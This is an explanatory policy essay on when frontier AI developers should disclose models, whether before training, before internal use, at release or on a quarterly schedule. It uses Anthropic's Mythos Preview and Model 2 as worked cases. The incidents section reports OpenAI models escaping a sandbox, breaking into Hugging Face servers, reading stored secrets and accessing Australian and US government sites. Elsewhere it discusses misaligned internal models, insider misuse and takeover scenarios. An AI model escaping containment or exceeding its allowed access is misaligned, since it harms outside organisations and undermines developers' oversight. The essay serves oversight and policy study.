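# Requiring AI developers to disclose models before training or internal use

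## How a model gets from training to release, and when disclosure can be required

Disclosure requirements for AI developers are rules that make companies tell others about the models they build, including what the models can do and how the company keeps them safe. The rules mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Most disclosure duties apply when a company releases a model to people outside the company. By then, the company's own staff have often worked with the model for weeks or months. Some proposals would therefore move the disclosure trigger (the event or date that makes the duty apply) to before staff start using the model or before its training starts.

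In an August 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, asked at which points AI companies should have to disclose information, whether under voluntary norms or by law. He preferred something like a quarterly report. Any answer depends on how developers make these models, because a frontier model passes through many versions, and staff may already rely on one version while the company is still training the next.

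### The stages of development

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic's own documents give the dates of the steps that matter most for disclosure.

A developer starts by deciding roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will learn from, usually after experiments with much smaller models. It then allocates computing power to the training run. At this point the developer knows how much it plans to spend and can forecast the result, but it has no model to test. It can still do a few safety checks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the danger that Mythos Preview might act against its developer's wishes, describes one such check. Before training, the company examines its training environments, the artificial tasks on which it will train the model, for tasks that a model could pass by cheating.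 Anthropic found and fixed many faults this way but acknowledges that it missed some.

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the data sources for Mythos Preview as the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what tasks it can do. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Anthropic's stated goal at this stage was an assistant that behaves according to the company's "constitution", a published description of how it wants its models to act.

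Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model that can be run and used. Anthropic calls them snapshots. It also kept a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, without the usual safeguards, so that testers could see what the model could do when it did not refuse. Expert trials on biological weapons take a long time, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot and used automated tests to check that this snapshot was comparable to the released model. For the automated tests, it reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved. A system card therefore describes a group of closely related versions, even when its title names one model.

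Staff begin trying checkpoints during training. Anthropic used to allow internal use of a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it first limited access to a small testing group for a 24-hour review, then opened an early version to wider internal use on 24 February 2026.

That date marks the start of internal deployment, or internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, defines the term as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. Some of that work went into research and into training other models. Anthropic also changed Mythos Preview's training several times after seeing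 the model misbehave in internal use, so the version that outsiders read about in April differed from the version that staff received in February.

### From internal use to public release

Anthropic then gave a few outsiders access before announcing the model, though the exact date is not public. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 26 March, reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. The draft described training as complete, and the company confirmed to Nolan that early-access customers were already testing the model. The public learned of Mythos Preview by accident, thirty days after its wide internal use began and twelve days before Anthropic published anything official about it.

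The announcement on 7 April opened Project Glasswing, a limited release for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says that more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 9 June it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the first model of the Mythos class that any customer could use.

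Mythos Preview was available internally for 42 days before its announcement, from 24 February to 7 April. This matches the "at least six weeks" given in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Fable 5 was released 105 days after 24 February. Neither number is an average. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back largely because it could find and exploit security flaws, and considered it a larger jump in ability than most of its earlier releases. For the industry as a whole, the paper gives only a range, "weeks or months".

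The general public never received Mythos Preview, but it did receive a successor, Fable 5. Anthropic offered this new model in two configurations. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. A single model can therefore be in public release and limited release on the same day, with different protections in each.

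Other models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and agentic work. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August report, quotes Anthropic's judgment that Model 2 was overall slightly more capable than Mythos 5.

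### What developers already publish

Frontier developers commonly publish system cards, which some call model cards. Anthropic publishes one with each major release. The card for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long and covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's tendency to act against instructions, and the decision on how widely to release it. It was the company's first card for a model it did not make generally available, so the practice can extend somewhat beyond public release. However, the card was published six weeks after internal use began.

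Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published Risk Reports. A system card covers one new model, while a Risk Report addresses the overall danger from all the models it covers, along with the safeguards around them. Anthropic expects to issue a Risk Report every three to six months. It publishes both kinds of document under its own policy, which it can change. A legal duty would have to define when such a document is due, in terms a court could apply.

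### The possible triggers

Six disclosure triggers come up repeatedly in the debate. The table applies each to Mythos Preview, using illustrative deadlines of 30 days where a rule allows time after an event and the last day of the quarter for quarterly reports.

| Disclosure trigger | When the duty would have fallen due for Mythos Preview | What the developer could report by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before the training run; the date is not public | Planned computing power, data and security; forecasts of ability, but no test results |
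| Before internal deployment | By 24 February 2026 | Results from early checkpoints and from any short review before use |
| Before release | Before 26 March if early-access customers count; by 7 April if only the announced programme counts; never if only general availability counts | Most test results, and the staff's experience with the model |
| Soon after release | By 7 May, counting from the announcement | The same, with some experience from outside users |
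| On a calendar (periodic report) | 31 March | The position of every model the rule covers, at whatever stage it has reached |
| After a material change (material-change report) | Late March, if the start of internal use counts as the change | What changed, and how the change affects the earlier assessment of risk |

The earlier the stage in the table, the less the developer has to report. Before training, it can describe its intentions and precautions, so a duty at that stage would suit questions such as how well the company guards its computers against theft. Anthropic could not have described Mythos Preview's capabilities at that point. It writes that early signs of very strong general capabilities appeared during training, and it based its decision to restrict the release on later tests.

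When disclosure is required before an event, the company also cannot lawfully take that step until the document is ready. With periodic reports, or reports due some weeks after the event, the company can proceed before disclosing.

A rule can use more than one trigger for disclosure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, used three in the version that applied when Mythos Preview went into internal use. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critical post about the case, reproduces the text. Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, and a discussion of any significantly more capable model when it deployed that model publicly. It also promised a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

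It is debatable whether Anthropic kept those promises. The post's author thinks early access for launch partners probably counted as public deployment, which would mean the discussion came weeks late, but is unsure whether the 30-day promise applied at all. The text did not define "public deployment" or set a deadline for the company's determination.

The policy's requirement to report on a schedule produced a clearer result. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes its models as they stood on 15 July, so it includes Model 2, which a duty tied to release would never have covered. The drawback was that the report was published thirty days after that date.

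### Who receives the information, and whether anyone must approve

The date of disclosure doesn't determine who reads the document, though people often argue as if it did. A developer can report to the public, to a regulator, to an outside evaluator with access to the model, or to rival companies under an agreement to share safety findings. Publication reaches all of these readers, including rivals, but the other routes can be much narrower, so a rule can require early disclosure to a small audience. Stix and colleagues, for example, propose system cards before internal deployment, but would share them with selected stakeholders such as cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Maheshwari and colleagues want a risk report whenever a company puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. They would send most of the measures concerning insider threats to regulators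 in confidence and leave them out of the public summary.

Anthropic disclosed different amounts about Mythos Preview to different audiences. It gave outside groups, including government organisations, access for testing and used their findings in its risk assessment, so they knew about the model before the assessment was published, as did early customers. When Anthropic published its Alignment Risk Update, it removed some passages because they could help people misuse the model or would reveal commercial secrets. It gave the full text to an internal review team and to technical staff more broadly, promised it to some external reviewers, and asked the reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. A customer can also be a rival, as with Google, which Anthropic lists as a launch partner.

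The remaining choice is between a duty to inform and a duty to wait for permission. Under a duty to inform, a developer that files a complete and truthful report on time may go ahead. Under an approval rule, an authority can refuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records a use of such a power in 2026, though after release. The US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A disclosure deadline set before training or internal use can look similar from inside the company, because work stops until the report is filed. The legal difference is still large, because a duty to inform gives the regulator no veto, though the regulator may have other powers to act on a report it dislikes. The subject here is duties to inform.

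## The case for disclosure before internal use or training

The argument for an earlier deadline consists of three claims and a conclusion:

1. Serious risks from a model begin before the company releases it.
2. People outside the company can act on a risk only if they learn of it first.
3. Duties that apply at release do not cover a model that the company never releases.
4. The duty should therefore apply before internal use, or before training where the risk starts during training.

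METR, an outside evaluator of frontier models, argued for the first claim in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Stix and colleagues developed the argument that April. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) added an explanation of why outsiders know so little about what happens inside a company.

They agree less about the remedy. METR asked companies to test models earlier and to publish their policies on unreleased models, but did not propose a filing deadline. Stix and colleagues came closest to the conclusion above by proposing system cards before internal deployment, though they addressed the idea to companies rather than legislators. Kwon and Casper set out several options and their drawbacks without choosing one.

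### When the risks begin

METR argues that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. It therefore objects to testing AI models before release in the same way as ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them because the main danger is to the customer.

The simplest example is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that training is harder to undo than use. A company that finds a problem can end the danger from use by shutting the model down, but the weights still exist and a thief can still copy them. METR therefore compares AI developers to researchers of dangerous pathogens, who must take strong security measures long before anyone applies their work. METR gives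 no example of a stolen frontier model. The seriousness of the risk depends on what a thief could do with the weights and how well the company guards them.

Employees could also misuse a model. Internal versions often have weaker safeguards, and some staff may be able to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who instructs the model to always act in that employee's interest. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept weaker safeguards because the users are employees rather than anonymous customers, and because the company controls the environment. These are fair reasons to worry less about casual misuse, but they are less reassuring if the people misusing the model are the company's leaders, who would also be supervising its use.

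The model itself might be misaligned, meaning its goals or behaviour differ from what its developer intended. An internal research model might be able to change the developer's code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Stix and colleagues described this danger in 2025 but acknowledged that there was no public evidence about how much access companies gave their internal models. METR adds that a model could misbehave during training, before anyone uses it for work.

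Finally, companies use their models to build better models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, according to Kwon and Casper. They argue that the public should care about internal use even if every released model is safe, because internal use affects which models come next and how soon. Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which each model helps build a more capable one, while people review less and less of the work. They also worry that a company could gain great power this way without anyone outside noticing. These are scenarios rather than findings. Faster research isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes dangerous when people can no longer check the results.

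These risks start at different times. A thief can take weights as soon as the company has saved a capable checkpoint, and a model can misbehave in training once it has tools. Misuse by employees mostly begins when they get access to the model, and the effect on research begins when they use it in their work. The first claim therefore holds for all four risks, but only theft and misbehaviour during training support a deadline before training.

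### What outsiders can see and do

After a release, outsiders learn about a model from users who report faults, researchers and journalists who investigate, and rivals who study the product. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to share. Some laws let officials demand documents, but officials need to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. The wait for a release can be long. Stix and colleagues note that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

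Kwon and Casper compare AI development with industries in which regulators get involved sooner. Drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. In both cases, the regulator can see what is happening when people understand the risks least.

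The drug comparison works better for a deadline before internal use than for one before training. A trial protocol explains what researchers plan to do with a substance that already exists. An AI developer about to start internal use similarly has a checkpoint it can test and a plan for who will use it, but before training it has only a plan for making the model. METR lists clinical trials with crash tests, as checks on products that mainly endanger the consumer, whereas a stolen or misbehaving model can harm people who have nothing to do with the company. That difference makes early notice more important, but it also makes a drug protocol a poor template for what the notice should contain. The nuclear example is an argument for on-site inspectors, who would be useful whatever the filing date.

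Outsiders could also act on the information. A national cybersecurity agency could help a company protect a large training run. Government testing institutes could keep staff free for when training ends. A regulator could question weak precautions while the company still had time to change them. None of this requires immediate publication. METR compares such disclosure to how researchers handle newly discovered software flaws, which they don't announce immediately, and it accepts that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

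### Models that the public never receives

The claim about unreleased models is nearly true by definition. Such models include Anthropic's Model 2 and the internal OpenAI research model that carried out most of the activity in what OpenAI calls the most severe incident involving its models. A law with a broadly defined scope may still cover them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act may do so.

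This claim shows that release should not be the only trigger for disclosure, but not that disclosure must come before training or internal use, since a quarterly report would also cover unreleased models. An earlier deadline adds a chance to act before the risk begins, so its value depends on what useful information the developer can provide by then.

### What a company could report before training

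At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did this, and to give more detailed information to trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) sets out what a company could share before a training run starts. The table gives the eight items, with the recipients and the main objection to each. A cluster is the group of linked computers used for the training run.

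| Information | Who would receive it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates of training | The public or the home government, after weighing commercial cost against public benefit | Rivals could infer release dates and costs |
| Expected computing power | The same | Rivals could infer the model's abilities and costs |
| Description of the pretraining data, such as how much biological data it includes | The same | Rivals could learn about valuable datasets; copyright holders could find evidence for lawsuits |
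| Expected capability level, and any risk threshold the model may approach | The same | Rivals could infer performance and costs |
| Plans for monitoring capabilities and risks during training | The public and the government, without details that would raise risk | Attackers could learn of security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, main energy source and total computing power of each cluster | The public; full details only to the government where publication would raise risk | Attackers could learn where training takes place; rivals could estimate costs |
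| Physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures | The public gets a statement that security is sufficient; the government gets the details | Attackers could find weaknesses |
| Which internal and external groups will evaluate the model, with what resources, and for how many weeks or months | The public | Attackers might target the evaluators, though Belfield thinks this would add little risk |

Belfield leaves open whether companies should disclose the first four items to the public or to the government. These are the items in which the company has the strongest commercial interest. The location of a cluster may be hard to keep secret anyway. Belfield expects the largest clusters to be so big that only a frontier training run would justify them, and satellite images can show their power supply.

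The paperwork should be modest, because a company planning an expensive training run already has this information. Governments could also check some items against others. For example, officials could use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training, to estimate roughly how well a model should perform. If a company reported a very large run but predicted a weak model, they would have a reason to ask why. A company that named its evaluators and their schedule in advance also could not quietly cut the testing short.

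The list is mostly plans and precautions, but the expected capability level is a forecast. Belfield accepts that training can produce surprises, so the list includes a plan for monitoring the run.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Metz and Stone (2026) report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards in its commercial products to see how far the models could go.

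*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, the models also read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. This is direct evidence that a misaligned model can endanger its developer and other organisations before release.

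OpenAI had warnings. By 26 May, models in testing had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models were responsible for the intrusion. Its full public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed on 26 August, at least 92 days after the models reached the internet.

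The delay was similar in Australia, where an OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website run by the government agency Services Australia. Medicare is the country's public health insurance programme. The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

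Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that the Australian government later released:

- The access took place on 19 June, Australian time.
- OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later.
- The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after another 29 days, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- Services Australia's staff saw the email on 11 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it.

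The Australian public learned of the event on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). The company later apologised for its response.

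Even then, the facts were not settled. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, its statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A company that reports quickly may therefore have to correct its report later, which is a reason to allow corrections rather than delay reporting.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Most of the activity it had found was routine research using public information, but by then it had notified dozens of outside organisations about possible effects on their systems. Transluce, an independent research lab, had found some of the activity itself by examining data on the open web. It also found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department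 of Education website, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

Transluce's findings qualify Kwon and Casper's claim that internal use produces no outside signals. A model that acts on other people's websites can leave traces there. However, outsiders can find those traces only after the model has acted, and Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI.

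### Whether earlier disclosure would have helped

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have described the main conditions of the evaluation in advance. It had trained its research model to be unusually persistent and to work closely with other agents, and had chosen to test its models on hacking tasks without the usual safeguards. A knowledgeable official who read that description might have asked how the company knew the models could not get out, and who had the authority to stop the test.

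OpenAI intended to keep the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, so the filing would probably also have given a false assurance that they would stay there. By 26 May OpenAI's staff knew that the sandbox had failed, and the company let the evaluation continue. The staff knew more than any regulator would have learned from an advance filing, so the filing alone might well have changed nothing. It could have helped if OpenAI had also had a duty to correct it. OpenAI would then have had to report the May escape to someone with no stake in finishing the evaluation, more than a month before the intrusion.

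The case for an advance filing is weaker for Medicare. The task was ordinary research, and OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. OpenAI would have had no reason to mention an Australian health website in a filing, and under Belfield's scheme the confidential details would have gone to the company's home government, the United States. The filing probably would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the access, unless it led to better monitoring. A strict deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened the 29 days that followed.

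The activity on US government websites raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI had to search records of past training and evaluation runs to find out what its models had done there. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, 2026) reports that AI systems have carried out such actions largely without their developers knowing at the time. A developer can't disclose these actions in advance if it only learns of them months later.

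The main objection to early disclosure is that a filing describes the risks a developer expects, while these incidents surprised the developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* similarly warns of "outcomes that developers may not have anticipated". If a rule required only a forecast of what might go wrong, the filing would probably have missed both the Medicare portal and Hugging Face incidents.

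But the general type of event was predictable. In January 2025, well over a year before these incidents, METR had warned that agents might pursue unintended goals during training and internal use. OpenAI failed to predict which systems its models would enter and how. A useful filing would therefore focus on facts the developer controls, such as what the model can reach, which safeguards are off, who monitors it, and who can stop it. An official could then notice that nobody is monitoring a model with internet access, without having to predict which systems it might enter. This answers part of the objection, though it still relies on officials asking good questions and on developers being right about their precautions.

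The incidents also show that a deadline before internal use can be too late. The models entered other organisations' systems while OpenAI was training and evaluating them. A rule that required developers to file before using a model internally for real work would not have required a filing before those training and evaluation runs, unless staff had already started working with the same models. A deadline before training would have been early enough, but OpenAI would have had no test results to report.

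An intermediate option is to require the filing before a model in training or evaluation first gets access to the open internet. By then the developer has a checkpoint to test and can describe the access it is about to give the model. This requirement would have covered the Medicare case, where OpenAI wanted the model to look up information online, but it would have missed the Hugging Face evaluation, because OpenAI thought the sandbox would keep those models off the internet.

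## The case for reports on a fixed calendar

Greenblatt accepts much of the argument for looking beyond release. He thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal deployment, so a deadline at release comes too late for most of it. He also worries that if all the safety paperwork is due at release, people in the company may start to act as though the danger begins then, even when they know better.

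Yet he opposes requiring disclosure at internal deployment, at least until AI progress speeds up greatly. He gives three reasons. A deadline before internal use would make safety staff rush even more than a deadline before release does. The details of the rule would become harder to settle as companies train and internally deploy models in more complex ways. And companies would resist unilaterally disclosing models they have not yet released.

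Greenblatt would accept a report that arrives after the risk from a particular model has begun. He acknowledges the drawback that a company reporting this way in effect uses its last model as evidence about its next one. He thinks this is fine while progress is fairly slow and continuous and the safeguards include a safety buffer, a margin that also covers somewhat stronger models.

### What the calendar rule would require

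The core of the proposal is a quarterly report. Greenblatt would also accept a report within about a month of each release, but he prefers a fixed schedule.

He would also require the next quarterly report to cover any unreleased model that is more than trivially ahead of the released ones and that staff have used for longer than some set period. He suggests two ways to reduce the burden. The duty could apply only above an absolute level of capability, provided people trust the process for measuring that level. The company could also wait a few months before reporting the information, which would give it time to decide what to disclose and make it less likely to reveal an upcoming release.

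Greenblatt leaves most of the numbers open, but they matter a great deal. Suppose the set period were 60 days, the permitted delay were 90 days, and Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026, so the model would have passed the 60-day mark on 25 April and belonged in the report for the quarter ending 30 June. Anthropic could have held back the part about the model until 28 September, 216 days after wide internal use began. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, so the public could be reading about a model that the company had already replaced.

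This makes the proposal a poor defence against the theft or misuse of any one model. It is better suited to guarding against the danger that a company's internal models pull far ahead of anything outsiders know about. Greenblatt thinks disclosure of unreleased models matters most in that situation, for example when they are more than a year ahead at the 2025 rate of progress, and especially when the company's engineers mostly manage teams of AI agents. Greater secrecy or the automation of AI research could open such a gap.

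A quarterly schedule may also be too frequent for thorough testing. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in a public history of its scaling policy that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But those were full rounds of testing, and a quarterly report could rely partly on earlier results.

In a scheduled report, a developer can also reassess its past decisions to use models internally, which it cannot do in a filing made before that use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to review the company's decisions to put certain models into internal use since the previous report. Anthropic has to explain how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since.

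### Deciding which unreleased models count

Greenblatt considered limiting the extra duty to internal models that are "way more capable" than released ones. He thought this would be tricky to define, and that a company could stretch the definition without doing anything brazen. He doesn't elaborate, but a model can be far ahead in coding and barely ahead in biology, and the company chooses which tests to run and how much weight to give them. It could therefore defend a judgment that its new model is only moderately better, whereas a company that misses a filing date has plainly broken the rule.

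Greenblatt's lower threshold, "non-trivially more capable", gives companies less discretion over whether to report, but still some. Anthropic reported on Model 2 even though it judged the model only slightly more capable than Mythos 5. Another company could have called the same difference trivial and reported nothing.

Developers have a stronger temptation to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences are more burdensome. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this problem in Anthropic's earlier policy. Declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A duty to disclose is far less burdensome than a pause, so the incentive should be weaker, but it would still exist.

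One way around the problem is to base the requirement on how the company uses a model rather than on how capable the model is. Anthropic's current policy mostly relies on the company's own judgment, since an internal model enters a Risk Report only if Anthropic determines that its risks "significantly exceed" those of models it has already covered. But any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. An inspector could check that use against the company's records more easily than a claim about overall capability, though people would still argue over what "large-scale" and "fully" mean.

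Greenblatt would want more frequent reports once AI greatly speeds up AI research, so that condition needs a definition too. Anthropic has tried to define a similar point for its own purposes, as a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The company revised its wording in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature would face the same difficulty if it wanted a quarterly rule to automatically require more frequent reports, and companies' lawyers would scrutinize the wording.

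### What a scheduled report should contain

A report that does not delay a release does not need to reach a verdict. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* therefore proposes that companies compile the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk, including security incidents, cases of misaligned behaviour, broken commitments and the views of relevant employees. The report would also identify risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out, but it would not have to estimate the overall level of risk.

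The alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Redwood Research expects that researchers who have to write one will start looking for reasons why the model is safe. The company would probably go ahead even if they couldn't make the case, so they would be under pressure to make a weak argument look strong.

The proposal itself takes up a serious objection, that developers should have to show that their models are safe and that just collecting evidence lets them avoid doing so. If the evidence is thin, saying that nobody has shown a serious risk sounds like permission to continue, whereas saying that the company cannot show that its model is safe sounds like a reason to stop. Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof but doubts that a badly argued safety case would lead anyone to take strong action. It wants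 companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

These reports depend on companies writing down bad news about themselves. Redwood Research therefore wants outside experts without financial conflicts to review them, ask for more information and comment publicly. Because this would be fairly expensive, Redwood is sympathetic to delaying the full version until AI speeds up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times or can do some entry-level technical jobs, but it wants companies to start pilots well before then.

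### Why release is still an attractive trigger

Tying reports to releases has a practical advantage over a fixed calendar, because a legislature can add new requirements to the system cards that companies already publish. Greenblatt concedes that this is convenient. He expects most new requirements to be tied to releases, and he is not sure this would be a mistake, because another process may be too hard to establish.

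The date of a release is also public. The Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2025), a US technology policy non-profit, cites the case of Google, which promised in 2023 to publish reports for all significant new public releases. In March 2025 the journalist Shakeel Hashim reported that Google had broken this promise. He needed no access to the company to find this out, because anyone could see the model and look for the report.

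A missing quarterly report would be just as obvious as a missing document at release, but outsiders would find it much harder to notice that a quarterly report had left out a model. After a release, they know which model the document should describe, but they have no list of a company's internal models to compare with its quarterly report. This seems the best argument for still requiring a document at release even if a legislature also requires quarterly reports.

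Companies may break their promises even when outsiders can see it, as Google's case also shows. CDT expects companies to have stronger reasons to break their transparency promises as models improve. A more capable model may earn more money, so a company could lose more if disclosure delays its release.

### The incentive to keep a model in-house

If a duty applies only at release, a company can avoid it by not releasing the model. One reader who replied to Greenblatt's post warned that risk assessments before release might therefore increase the chance of a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors without the public knowing.

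*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) describes a loop in which an internal model helps build a more capable successor. That successor either has the ability and desire to take over once it is public, or is used inside the company to build the next model. If the internal model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on. By the time anyone tests a dangerous successor for public release, developers may have made the decisive mistake several models earlier.

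On this view, delaying releases while internal work continues makes matters worse because it widens the gap between internal and public models. Society then has less time to understand what is coming, fewer people have access to the strongest systems, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models. The post tentatively advises against delaying public deployment unless development and internal deployment slow down as well. If a model can automate most AI research, the post would have companies release it publicly before using it for that research.

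A public release also gives criminals access, and the post's author accepts that delaying it probably reduces misuse in the short term. Rivals could use the released model to speed up their own research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback. The author thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh these drawbacks, but is far from confident.

It is less clear how much of this applies to disclosure. The post lists three delays that have happened: Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, US export controls on Fable 5 and US restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. None of them came from a duty to publish a document. The post also counts the reports that California and New York tie to public release among the rules that could cause delay, but it gives no example of a company keeping a model in-house to avoid one. A company that doesn't release a frontier model gives up revenue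 that would usually far exceed the cost of a system card. The incentive to avoid a report would matter more for a model that the company could do without selling, perhaps because it was more valuable for internal research, or for one whose dangers the company would rather not describe.

A fixed calendar removes most of the incentive to keep a model internal, provided it covers internal models on the same terms as released ones, because a report is then due whether or not the company releases anything. Greenblatt's version does not go quite that far. It lets a company leave out an unreleased model if the model is only slightly ahead, if staff have not yet used it for long enough, or if the permitted delay has not ended. These exceptions make the rule less burdensome for companies, but each leaves a small incentive to keep a model internal. His alternative of reporting within a month of release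 leaves a larger incentive because release would still trigger the duty to report, although the paperwork could no longer delay the launch.

### Auditing the company instead of each model

In another reply to Greenblatt's post, a commenter suggested focusing on company policies instead of individual models. Each company would have its own policies on when to test and on what results to disclose and when. Outside auditors would judge whether those policies were transparent enough and adequate for the risks, and would check that the company followed them. The commenter noted that Anthropic had already had its management system audited against an international standard, but thought this type of audit missed the most important safety questions.

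*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much fuller version. Auditors would get secure access to confidential material, such as training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. They would examine internal deployment and safety decisions as well as products.

How often auditors need to return depends on what they examine. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels at which a company's internal auditors, who report to its board, could work.

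| Level of audit | What auditors examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards such as filters work | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, who oversees them and how staff raise concerns | Slowest | Low |

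The comparison suggests that a calendar works much better for information that changes slowly. A quarterly report on who can stop a dangerous test will probably still be accurate when the next report is due, but one on a model's abilities may not be. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters with extra reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. Their audit findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Audits would still need to be triggered by events, though auditors could make some of the timing decisions that a statute would otherwise have to specify.

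A governance audit might have helped in the Hugging Face case, because auditors could have asked beforehand who could halt a test and on what evidence. But OpenAI might not have changed anything in response.

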